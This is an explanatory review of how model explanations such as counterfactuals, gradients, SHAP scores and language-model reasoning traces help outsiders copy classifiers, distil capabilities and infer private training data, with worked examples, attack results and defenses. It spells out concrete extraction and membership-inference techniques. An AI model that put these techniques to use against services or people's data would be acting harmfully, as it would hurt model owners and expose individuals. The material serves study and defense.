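# Exposing a model's reasoning as a route to copying its capabilities

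## What can a model's explanations give away?

A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Companies often sell access to a model but keep its weights private. The customer's software sends a request, or query, through an application programming interface (API) to the company's servers, which run the model on the input and return the output. Many services also return some explanation with the output. Explanations help users, but they also contain information about the model that can help someone copy it, train a competing model or infer private data.

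Developers have several reasons for keeping weights secret. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) puts cost first. Collecting the data is expensive, and searching for a good design often costs more than the final training run. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) adds that a model may leak sensitive facts about its training data, and that people can game a model they can inspect. A spammer with a private copy of a spam filter, for instance, can test messages against it until one gets through.

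### What the customer sees

A lender might use a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to decide on loans. At a minimum, the classifier returns a label, "approve" or "refuse". Many services also return a confidence value, the probability the model assigns to the label.

A counterfactual explanation gives a slightly changed input that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. Ideally, the change is as small as possible and everything else stays the same. One refusal can have several counterfactuals, since paying off a debt might also have changed the decision.

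A feature attribution instead gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the decision. For the same refusal, it might give income a score of −2 and existing debts −1.5, meaning both counted against the applicant and income counted more. One common method, LIME, fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior around that case and uses the simple model's coefficients as the scores. Another is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP belongs to a family of methods that *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls additive, because their scores must sum to a fixed quantity such as the model's prediction.

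A language model's explanation is text, like the rest of its output. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning summary is a shortened account that the provider shows in place of the trace. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) gives an example using a school-level math problem. The task is to find the number k for which ka + b points in the same or the opposite direction as a − 3b, given the vectors a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini returned a few lines of algebra ending in k = −1/3 and a reasoning summary, while the trace stayed on OpenAI's servers. The summary lays out a plan (work out both vectors, set them proportional, solve) but contains no arithmetic.

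A trace is usually much longer and messier than a worked solution. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, the company's Claude models restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon the paths that fail. In a sample that Zhang and colleagues used, traces from DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, averaged about 6,100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

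Providers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they reveal. Anthropic never returns the raw trace. The customer gets a summary or nothing, depending on a setting, and pays for the hidden tokens either way. The response also includes a block containing an encrypted copy of the full trace, which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI describes a similar block, as does Google in *Gemini thinking*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek returns the full trace with the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* page.

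Despite this risk, there are reasons to offer explanations. Wachter and colleagues argue that a person affected by a decision may want to understand it, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again. For example, an applicant who earns £40,000 can dispute a decision if the explanation shows that it was based on an income of £30,000. Developers use explanations for debugging, since a large attribution on an irrelevant feature suggests a fault in the data or the training. Reasoning traces also help with oversight, because a person or a second model can read them for signs of misbehavior. Researchers call the ease of detecting misbehavior this way monitorability. It depends partly on faithfulness, which is how closely the stated explanation matches what produced the output.

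### What an outsider can take

Model extraction means building a copy of a model by querying it, without access to its weights. The copy's accuracy is the share of inputs on which it gives the correct answer. Its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. These two measures can conflict. Suppose a lender's classifier misjudges 10 of 100 applicants. A perfect copy misjudges the same 10, so it has 100% fidelity but 90% accuracy. A copy that judges all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but 90% fidelity.

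Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on the copier's motive. Someone who wants free loan decisions needs accuracy, and would prefer a copy without the original's mistakes. Fidelity matters to someone looking for applications that would fool the lender, because a trick found on the copy has to work on the original. Fidelity also depends on the inputs chosen for the comparison, since a copy can agree with the original on typical applicants and disagree on unusual ones. Jagielski and colleagues call a copy functionally equivalent when it agrees with the original on every possible input. Even then, the weights may differ, because many sets of weights can produce identical behavior.

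A language model's explanations can also give away a capability, such as solving math problems. The usual way to transfer a capability is distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) dates the method to 2015 work on image classifiers by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in which the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities. An outsider with API access to a commercial language model generally gets much less information. In the setting that *SODA* (2026) describes, the student's developer has only the teacher's text, and the standard method is supervised fine-tuning on it. Distillation without the provider's permission is called adversarial distillation. It succeeds if the student can solve problems that it could not solve before, even if it words its answers differently from the teacher or disagrees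 with it on some problems.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example texts, adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to write each text, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of learning from example solutions. A rule scores the attempts (for the vector problem, a program could check for −1/3), and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model must therefore produce some good attempts by itself, whereas fine-tuning on a teacher's text gives it good solutions to learn from.

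Attackers can also target private data about people who may have no dealings with them. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a lender trained a model only on customers who had defaulted, learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal that they had defaulted. Model inversion reconstructs all or part of a record, such as an applicant's income. It can expose people in the training data as well as people who only submitted an application and received an explanation. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed this literature in *SoK* and found 25 studies that used explanations in attacks: 13 on extraction, nine on membership inference and four on inversion, with one study counted twice.

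### Copying without any explanation

Attackers can extract a model without seeing its explanations, so any claim about the danger of explanations needs a baseline for what predictions alone reveal. The classic baseline comes from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). At the time, the prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values along with labels, and for some models those values are enough to recover the weights by algebra.

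The simplest case is logistic regression, a standard classifier for yes-or-no decisions. It multiplies each of the d features by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the total z into a probability p:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Anyone who sees the exact probability p can reverse the conversion and compute z = ln(p / (1 − p)). They also know the features, because they chose them. Only the d weights and β remain unknown, and each query gives one linear equation in them. So d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, provided the equations are linearly independent, meaning that none follows from the others.

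Suppose the lender's model has just two features, income and debts in thousands of pounds, and returns the probability of approval. There are three unknowns, and three queries might give the following (the probabilities are rounded here, but the service returns them exactly):

| Income | Debts | Probability of approval | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 4.7% | 30w₁ + 10w₂ + β = −3 |
| 45 | 10 | 50% | 45w₁ + 10w₂ + β = 0 |
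| 30 | 20 | 0.25% | 30w₁ + 20w₂ + β = −6 |

The only solution is w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = −0.3 and β = −6, which is the lender's entire model.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic models they had trained on public data sets. The copies took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and they gave the same labels as the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices, an extraction would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features and not on the amount of training data, so a model trained on millions of records can take as few queries to copy as one trained on hundreds. They also ran extractions through Amazon's live service, against models in their own accounts. One took 650 queries and 70 seconds, another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and both copies matched the originals on all tested inputs.

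Returning only labels gives limited protection. For several kinds of model, the team still reached more than 99% agreement, using up to 100 times as many queries. Size is a better protection. A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries to copy almost perfectly, and Jagielski and colleagues prove that for some networks the number of queries needed for an exact copy grows exponentially with the network's width. Nobody copies a modern language model by solving for its weights in this way.

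### What an explanation adds to a query

If the lender now returns only labels, a customer refused at an income of 30 and debts of 10 learns only that z is below zero, which rules out very little. If the lender also gives the counterfactual that an income of 45 would just have been enough, the customer learns that z is approximately zero at that point and so has a whole equation again. The lender then loses much of the protection it gained by hiding the probability.

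Feature attributions can give away more. In the simplest case, a linear score with features that vary independently, SHAP multiplies each weight by the applicant's value minus the average. If the average applicant has an income of 40 and debts of 5, the refused applicant's scores are 0.2 × (30 − 40) = −2 and −0.3 × (10 − 5) = −1.5, the figures given earlier. Anyone who knows the averages can recover both weights from one query by dividing each score by the corresponding difference. A third party who knows the weights and the averages can also compute the applicant's income from the explanation.

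Milli and colleagues make the same point about gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes and which underlie many attribution methods for images. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query reveals all of them, however many features the model has. This is why Oksuz and colleagues object to the common habit of calling every model with hidden weights a "black box". The term covers both services that return labels and services that return gradients, even though gradients can give an attacker nearly as much to learn from as the weights themselves would.

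They propose to measure the contribution of an explanation as a difference:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M is a measure of the attack's success, such as fidelity, and A is the attacker, who sees the ordinary output o, has background knowledge K and may make Q queries. The explanation e appears only in the first term, so an experiment must keep everything else the same, which is a demanding standard. Many published attacks also change the query strategy or the model design when they add the explanation, so a high success rate does not show how much the explanation contributed.

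The same comparison works for language models. Here M is the student's score on a set of problems, o is the teacher's answers, and e is the teacher's reasoning traces. Researchers train one student on the answers and traces, and another on the answers alone. Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which students given the traces did substantially better.

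## How do explanations help someone copy a classifier?

A classifier splits its possible inputs into regions, such as "approve" and "refuse". The border between two regions is the decision boundary, and anyone who knows the whole boundary can predict every decision. Counterfactual explanations give points close to this boundary, and feature attributions can show how it is tilted.

### One counterfactual can give away a linear rule

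Suppose a lender looks at two features, a and b, and approves anyone for whom 3a + 4b is at least 25. An applicant at (1, 3) scores 15. The lender refuses and says the nearest point it would have approved is (2.2, 4.6). The applicant knows neither the weights nor the threshold.

The shortest route from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle. Here the route is the change from (1, 3) to (2.2, 4.6), which is (1.2, 1.6). So the boundary passes through (2.2, 4.6) at right angles to (1.2, 1.6), and only one line does that:

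1.2a + 1.6b = 10

Multiplying by 2.5 gives 3a + 4b = 25, the lender's rule. After one query, the applicant has a copy that makes the same decision as the lender for every possible applicant. One query is enough for any number of features, whereas solving equations from exact probabilities takes one more query than there are features.

This method depends on how "nearest" is measured, which in the example is by straight-line distance. If the lender instead adds up the changes in each feature, the smallest change is to raise b alone, and the explanation is (1, 5.5). This gives the applicant one point on the boundary and shows that b counts for more than a, but not how much more. A second refused applicant, at (3, 2), would get (3, 4), and the line through the two points is again 3a + 4b = 25. Explanations that change a single feature are easier for people to act on, and they slow the copier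 down, but the copier still needs only about one explanation per feature.

Many lenders would explain only refusals, since an approved applicant has little reason to ask. A random query then yields an explanation only if the lender refuses it. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) shows that the chance of copying a linear rule with n random queries is 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, where v is the share of possible inputs the lender refuses. If v is 40%, one query succeeds 40% of the time and five queries succeed 92% of the time. If the lender also explains approvals, one query is always enough to copy the rule.

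*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows when a few well-chosen queries are enough to recover a linear classifier exactly, including when the counterfactuals are designed to stay valid if the model changes slightly. Oksuz and colleagues also describe an attack by Khouna and colleagues on decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. The attack recovers trees exactly, often with far fewer queries than an earlier method that used no explanations.

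### Curved boundaries

Neural networks usually have curved or many-sided boundaries, so a single explanation cannot determine the whole boundary. But Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the line from an input to its nearest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. Each explanation therefore gives the copier a flat surface that touches the boundary at one point and approximates it nearby.

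With enough of these surfaces, the copier can enclose the approved region, much as a many-sided polygon encloses a circle. The equivalent of a polygon in higher dimensions is a polytope, and mathematicians already had results on how well polytopes approximate curved shapes. Dissanayake and Dutta use one of them to show how fast the copy improves. They assume that the approved region is convex (a straight line between two approved points never leaves it) and that the test inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. For large n, the average share of inputs on which the copy disagrees with the original then shrinks in proportion to

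n^(−2/(d − 1))

where n is the number of explanations and d the number of features. With three features, doubling the number of explanations halves the error. With 11 features, halving the error takes 32 times as many explanations, and with 23 features it takes 2,048 times as many.

The formula offers little reassurance to a lender with many features, because it describes only copies assembled from flat surfaces in this way. Someone who trains a neural network on the explanations can do much better, as the experiments below show. The convexity assumption also rarely holds in practice.

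Their second bound drops convexity. It covers networks of a common type whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, so that one nearest counterfactual on a piece reveals all of it. They divide the space of inputs into small cells and count the k cells that the boundary crosses. For each of these cells, some share of all inputs has its nearest counterfactual there, and v is the smallest such share. The chance that n random queries recover the boundary is at least

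1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

If k is 7 and v is 5%, 100 queries have at least a 96% chance of success. If k is 70 and v is 0.5%, the same chance requires about 1,500 queries. A more complicated boundary raises k and lowers v, which is why complex models are harder to copy this way. The paper gives no method for calculating k and v for a real network, so a lender could not use the bound to set a safe limit on queries.

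### Training a copy on counterfactuals

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) introduced the first attack of this kind in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. The attacker collects the classifier's decisions and counterfactuals, treats both as labeled examples, and trains a new network on them. They tested the attack on small neural networks trained on three public data sets. One network predicted whether people in US census records earned more than $50,000, one whether defendants in Florida would reoffend (the COMPAS data), and one whether Taiwanese credit card holders would default. For comparison, they trained other copies on labels alone, using every record they had set aside for the attack.

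The table gives the fidelity of copies made without knowledge of the target's architecture.

| Data set | 100 queries with counterfactuals | 1,000 queries with counterfactuals | Labels only (number of queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 89% | 95% | 81% (8,059) |
| COMPAS | 89% | 93% | 85% (1,192) |
| Credit card default | 97% | 98% | 89% (4,948) |

The comparison probably overstates how much the counterfactuals help. About 76% of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that predicted a low income for everyone would match the label-only copy's accuracy of 76%. The credit card data show the same pattern at 78%. These label-only copies may have learned little beyond the most common answer, and a better attack using only labels would have narrowed the gap. Some of the benefit may also come from balanced training data, since adding a counterfactual to every query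 gives the copy equal numbers of both outcomes.

Copying works considerably better when the copier knows what typical inputs look like. On the census data, a copier who knew only the distribution of each individual feature still reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries, compared with about 85% for one who knew nothing and picked values at random. Knowing the target's architecture made almost no difference. Receiving several varied counterfactuals per query helped the copier, which creates a tradeoff because variety also helps an applicant who cannot make the first suggested change.

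Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, found a flaw in this way of training. A network trained to separate two groups of points tends to put its boundary in the middle of the gap between them. In the loan example, the refused applicant is at (1, 3) and the counterfactual at (2.2, 4.6). A boundary halfway between them would be the line 3a + 4b = 20, so the copy would approve an applicant at (2, 4), who scores 22, but the lender refuses that applicant. Wang and colleagues call this decision boundary shift. The shift is worst when the original queries are few and far from the real boundary.

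Wang and colleagues' remedy is to ask for the counterfactual of the counterfactual. Suppose the lender's explanations overshoot the boundary slightly, so that the applicant at (1, 3) receives (2.32, 4.76), which scores 26. The counterfactual of that point is a nearby refusal, (2.08, 4.44), which scores 24. A copy trained on these two points, without the original query, can correctly place its boundary midway between them. For a linear model, they prove that one such pair is enough for an exact copy.

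They tested the method on small neural networks, using two artificial data sets and three real ones (two on consumer credit and one on Boston house prices), with 100 runs at each number of queries. With few queries, the paired method had the highest average fidelity on all five data sets, and its results generally varied less from run to run. With more queries, the gaps between all the methods, including copying from labels alone, shrank. So counterfactuals mainly reduce the number of queries a copier needs, and a copier who can get enough labels can do without them.

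Requiring counterfactuals to have higher confidence, so that they lie further past the boundary, may do little to protect the model. Fidelity hardly changed when Wang and colleagues varied the required confidence from 60% to 90%. Neural networks tend to become very confident within a short distance of the boundary, so even a point with 90% confidence lies close to it.

They also suggest explaining decisions in one direction only, which would block the second request. Dissanayake and Dutta got around that restriction by changing how the copy learns. Ordinary training treats the counterfactual as a typical approved applicant and pushes the copy's probability of approval there toward 1. This moves the copy's boundary away from the counterfactual and toward the refused applicants. Their "clamping" loss asks only that the probability be at least 0.5. If p is the copy's probability of approval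 at a counterfactual, the penalty is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p) − ln 2, if p is at most 0.5

and zero if p is higher. At p = 0.2 the penalty is 0.22, and at p = 0.5 it is zero. Ordinary training would still impose a penalty of 0.69 at p = 0.5 and keep pushing. With clamping, the copy's boundary can settle close to the counterfactuals, where the real one is.

Dissanayake and Dutta compared the two kinds of training using 400 queries, with explanations only for refusals. The targets were again small neural networks. HELOC, the fourth data set, covers home equity loans.

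| Data set | Typical inputs, ordinary training | Typical inputs, clamping | Random inputs, ordinary training | Random inputs, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit card default | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| HELOC | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

These are average fidelities for copies with the same architecture as the target. Using a different architecture lowered the clamping method's fidelity by at most two points.

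That experiment used counterfactuals meant to be the nearest ones. Dissanayake and Dutta also tried other kinds on the HELOC data, with 200 queries. These counterfactuals changed few features, left fixed features unchanged, were real approved applicants, or would stay valid after small changes to the model. Many of them lay well inside the approved region, yet clamping still reached 95% or 96% fidelity on typical inputs. The exception was C-CHVAE, which uses a neural network to generate realistic applicants. With its counterfactuals, clamping reached only 82% fidelity on typical inputs, and on random inputs it did worse than ordinary training (78% against 85%). So for most methods, the copier does not need the exact geometry of the loan example.

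### Protecting counterfactuals

Monitoring for suspicious queries works poorly here. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their attack needs only a few hundred queries, which the attacker can choose in advance, so the traffic may look like ordinary use. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proposes adding a digital watermark to the explanations, instead of making them worse, so that copies can be recognized afterwards. This can help an owner who finds a copy on sale, but not if a competitor uses it privately.

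Differential privacy can make the explanations themselves less precise. It mathematically limits how much any one training record can affect a system's output, and developers achieve it by adding noise, usually during training. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, 2025) tested it in the classifier, in a separate network that generated the counterfactuals, and in both. The tests used California housing data and brain recordings (EEG), three noise settings (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, where higher is noisier), and between 50 and 1,000 queries.

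On the housing data, copies of the unprotected system reached 70% fidelity with 50 queries and 80% with 1,000. With the most noise in the explainer, they reached only 50% and 72%. Guessing would achieve about 50%, since the classifier sorts houses into those above and below the median price. Adding noise to both the classifier and the explainer gave more protection than adding it to one. With the middle noise setting in the classifier, adding noise to the explainer lowered the best fidelity from 75% to about 71%.

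Adding noise to the explainer made its explanations much worse. Without noise, switching from the original input to its counterfactual raised the model's probability for the desired outcome by 0.49 on average. With the most noise, the increase was only 0.055, which will often be too little to change the decision. The counterfactuals also became much less realistic, and their error on a test of how well they fit the original data rose from 0.11 to 1.12. Even with this much noise, a copier reached 72% fidelity after 1,000 queries, eight points less than without the noise. Adding noise to the classifier, by contrast, makes the decisions themselves worse. On the EEG data, the highest noise setting cut accuracy from 94% to 85%, and the share of positive cases that the model detected from 90% to 66%.

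Differential privacy is designed to protect individual training records. As Oksuz and colleagues note, a model can satisfy it fully and still be easy to copy. Any protection against copying is a side effect of the noise. They cite an earlier experiment by Ezzeddine's group in which noisy counterfactuals lowered the copies' fidelity toward that of copies made without counterfactuals. That is about the best one can expect from changing the explanations, since the copier still sees the model's decisions.

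### Gradients and other attributions

A single gradient gives away the weights of a linear model, as described earlier. Milli and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. The network then adds up the units' outputs, each multiplied by a further weight:

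f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h max(A_h·x, 0)

Here h is the number of hidden units, and A₁ to A_h are their lists of input weights. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient is constant. When a unit switches on, the gradient jumps by an amount that gives that unit's weights.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f = 2 max(a − b, 0) + max(a + 2b, 0)

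At (1, 3) only the second unit is on, and the gradient is (1, 2). At (4, 3) both units are on, and the gradient is (3, 0). The difference is (2, −2), which is the first unit's input weights, (1, −1), times its output weight, 2. A unit 2 max(b − a, 0) switching off would cause the same jump, so the difference alone doesn't show which of the two units the network contains. Milli and colleagues resolve this ambiguity for the whole network with about two more queries per unit.

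This gradient-based approach provably finds a functionally equivalent copy, with high probability, using a number of queries proportional to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units. The number of queries does not depend on d, the number of inputs. If the service returned only the network's output, the copier would need at least on the order of d × h queries. For example, a network that takes 784-pixel images and has 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights to find, and each gradient supplies 784 numbers at once.

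The proof assumes the copier can get exact gradients and outputs for any input they choose. It also assumes that the hidden units' input weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. Two further assumptions, that each vector has length one and that no two point in the same direction, only simplify the notation. The theorem does not cover deeper networks.

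Milli and colleagues trained copies to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs. They used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). On MNIST, a copy of a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, copying the same type of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. For two much larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed for 75% accuracy only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the copier used ResNet-18 to imitate VGG11.

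Services that explain image classifiers often return a processed gradient as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered to the classification. One common kind of processing, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients at many slightly altered versions of the image. Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad and found that it gave practically no protection against copying.

Later results on processed gradients are mixed. Oksuz and colleagues review MEGEX, an attack by Miura and colleagues for a copier who has no suitable images and must generate them. With raw gradients on CIFAR-10, MEGEX reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while a similar attack without explanations needed 20 million. SmoothGrad and another processed gradient helped the copier on two other image collections, but less so on CIFAR-10. Even with raw gradients, paying for millions of queries would deter many copiers.

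Other attacks use attributions as extra training material. In DTMEA, a method by Yan and colleagues, the copy learns to reproduce the target's attributions along with its predictions. This is one of the better-controlled comparisons in the review, because the attack without explanations was otherwise much the same. Attributions raised accuracy by as much as 1.3 percentage points on MNIST and 9.3 on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues applied the idea to models that classify networks of connected items, such as the atoms in a molecule, and raised fidelity by up to 11.6 points on one data set.

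SHAP and LIME scores can also guide the choice of queries. AUTOLYCUS, an attack by Oksuz's group, uses them to identify which features matter near an input, then varies those features to find the model's decision boundary. It closely copied a logistic regression model of breast cancer data with 100 queries. It did not work on images, where a single pixel's score carries little information, and complex decision trees required more varied starting data. The query count understates how much information the service reveals, because computing one set of SHAP or LIME scores can involve running the model many times.

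So far, adding noise to attributions has not worked well as a defense against copying. In one test that Oksuz and colleagues cite, a simple distortion of the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by less than 0.7 points. Withholding the explanations may not remove the copier's whole advantage, because a copier can estimate attributions from the model's predictions. In another image experiment, these estimates preserved part of the benefit.

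### Larger models and language models

Explanations help less with copying larger models. In Milli and colleagues' experiments, they cut the number of queries needed by a factor of a thousand for the simplest model but only ten for the largest, which was tiny by current standards. In their 2026 review, Oksuz and colleagues found mostly attacks on tabular data and images, and little mature work on text or language models.

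The closest evidence comes from developers distilling their own models. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) used language models as text classifiers, for example to decide whether a review is positive. A counterfactual of "I loved the movie" is "I hated the movie". They compared students trained on a small number of ordinary texts with students trained on the same number of texts, half of which were counterfactuals of the other half. With eight texts, counterfactuals raised a student's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 67% to 76%. With 512, the difference was small on most data sets and sometimes negative. Results were less regular with the largest teacher, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. Counterfactuals added six points on restaurant reviews with eight texts and nothing with 512, but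 on a grammar test they still added two to four points with 512.

This is weak evidence about attacks. The students saw the teacher's probabilities for each text, and the benefit was much smaller without them. Another language model, not the teacher, wrote the counterfactuals, and the researchers checked that each one changed the teacher's decision. They also measured the students' accuracy rather than their fidelity to the teacher.

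Text is also harder to work with than the numbers in the loan example. There, the direction of the change from (1, 3) to (2.2, 4.6) gives the model's weights. Replacing "loved" with "hated" shows that the word matters, but an outsider who sees only the words has no such direction to measure and cannot turn the replacement into an equation for the weights.

A decision boundary needs a new definition when the model writes free-form answers. *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) studies models that answer a question from an accompanying passage. Its counterfactual is a slightly edited passage that leads the teacher to give a particular different answer. For that question, the boundary consists of the passages for which the teacher assigns both answers equal probability. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, students from Google's T5 family whose training included 32 pairs of original and edited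 passages gave about nine percentage points more exactly correct answers than students trained only on unedited passages. This was again cooperative distillation, and another model wrote the edits.

A loan classifier has one boundary, and every explanation helps locate it. Under Kehelella and Dutta's definition, a language model has a separate boundary for every question and every pair of possible answers, so finding a point on one of them does little to locate the rest. Gradients would avoid this problem, but the commercial language model services described earlier return both their answers and their explanations as text.

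## What do explanations reveal about training data and private inputs?

Copying a model mainly harms its owner, but explanations can also harm the people whose data the model handles. An explanation can show that someone's record was in the training data, or reveal what someone entered to get a decision.

### Attribution scores and membership

Training makes a classifier more confident about the records in its training data, which tends to push the decision boundary away from them. Far from the boundary, a small change to a record hardly affects the output, so the gradient is close to zero for every feature. Shokri, Strobel and Zick used this to test whether a record was in the training data, in what Oksuz and colleagues call the foundational analysis of the problem.

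The lender's model from earlier shows the effect. Its score is z = 0.2 × income − 0.3 × debts − 6, and the gradient of the approval probability p is each weight multiplied by p(1 − p). An applicant with an income of 45 and debts of 10 is on the boundary (p = 50%) and gets the gradient (0.05, −0.075). With an income of 30, p is 4.7% and the gradient shrinks to about (0.009, −0.014). The test measures how widely the scores φ₁ to φ_d spread around their average m:

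Var(φ) = (φ₁ − m)² + … + (φ_d − m)²

This gives 0.0078 for the applicant on the boundary and 0.00026 for the one with the lower income. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if its spread is at or below a threshold τ.

An applicant can also have a small spread just because the case is clear-cut. The test therefore works only if training has pushed the boundary further from the training records than from similar records not used in training. This is most likely when a model overfits, meaning it does much better on its training records than on new ones.

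The attacker needs the person's full record and a good value for the threshold τ. Shokri and colleagues first estimated the worst case by using the best possible threshold, which requires knowing who the members are. They then took thresholds from shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains on similar data. With three shadow models, the attack worked almost as well as with the best threshold, but this version assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture and training settings.

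They tested six data sets. Half the records in each test were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data set | Features | Model's accuracy on training records | Model's accuracy on new records | Gradient test against guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 600 | 100% | 75% | Better |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Better |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No better |
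| CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No better |
| Diabetes patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No better |
| Census income | 24 | 85% | 85% | No better |

The models trained on diabetes patient and census income data barely overfit, and no attack on them worked, including attacks that used the model's predictions. The image models overfit badly, but the spread of the gradient varied so much from image to image that it couldn't be used to tell which images were in the training data. On artificial data, the size of the gradient was clearly related to membership in the training data with 1,000 to 10,000 features, but almost unrelated with 100 or fewer, so a loan model with a few dozen features would probably be a poor target.

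The gradient also added little to what the predictions revealed. When Shokri and colleagues combined several kinds of information, the attack did no better than with the most useful kind alone. If the attacker could calculate the model's error on a record, neither the confidence values nor the explanation helped further. The gradient test matters most for services that return only a label and an explanation.

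### Stronger attacks on image models

Later attacks succeeded on images by using the explanation differently. Liu and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, used attributions to rank an image's pixels, altered the most or least important ones, and tracked how the model's confidence changed. Confidence generally falls further for members of the training set. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, the attack reached about 0.92 or 0.93 with each of seven explanation methods.

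An average like this can hide how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. With a threshold that flagged only 0.1% of non-members, Liu and colleagues identified between 2.2% and 3.7% of members. Part of the improvement came from querying the model many times. A version that chose which regions to alter without using any explanation still did much better than older attacks.

The explanation did help the attack against MemGuard, a defense that distorts a model's confidence values to hide whether a record was in the training data. The attack still reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 because MemGuard left the attributions unchanged.

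*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs neither the label nor the confidence values. Tests on 15 explanation methods and three image collections found up to 74.9% more leakage than Liu and colleagues had reported. The explanations that leaked most shared features such as a few extreme gradient values or a strong reaction to small changes in the image. Limiting extreme scores, hiding some scores and adding noise cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. These defenses worked better than noise has against copying, but the results cover only membership inference on images.

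### Explanations that show training records

Some methods explain a decision by pointing to examples. Influence functions estimate how much each training record contributed to a prediction, so a lender could tell a refused applicant that the decision depended mostly on three past customers who defaulted. ProtoDash, one of the methods Ben Hmida and colleagues tested, picks a few representative records from a data set.

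If the service's explanations show real training records, anyone who recognizes a customer in them can tell, without a statistical test, that the customer was in the training data. They may also learn the rest of the record. An attacker could collect more records by submitting varied applications. The prediction alone would not have identified anyone.

An attacker who already has someone's record can submit it and check whether the explanation returns the same record. This can happen because a training record can strongly influence the model's prediction for itself. Cohen and colleagues used this self-influence to infer whether a record was in the training data, but Oksuz and colleagues point out that they computed it with access to the model and its training process. The result is therefore better evidence of what a company's own staff or auditors could learn than of the risk from customers.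 A lender could avoid the problem by using invented examples in its explanations.

### The distance to a counterfactual

If training pushes the boundary away from the training records, those records should also be further from their counterfactuals. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) turned this into a test that needs just one explanation per person. The attacker guesses that a person's record was in the training data if the distance to its counterfactual is above a threshold. In the earlier example, the applicant at (1, 3) received the counterfactual (2.2, 4.6), a distance of 2.

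A distance of 2 might be large for one applicant and ordinary for another, so a more careful version of the attack uses shadow models. The attacker trains these models on data that leaves the applicant out, gets a counterfactual from each, and checks whether the real distance is unusual compared with the distances to these counterfactuals. This requires data similar to the lender's and knowledge of how the lender trains its model and generates counterfactuals. Neither version needs the model's confidence values or the correct decision for the applicant.

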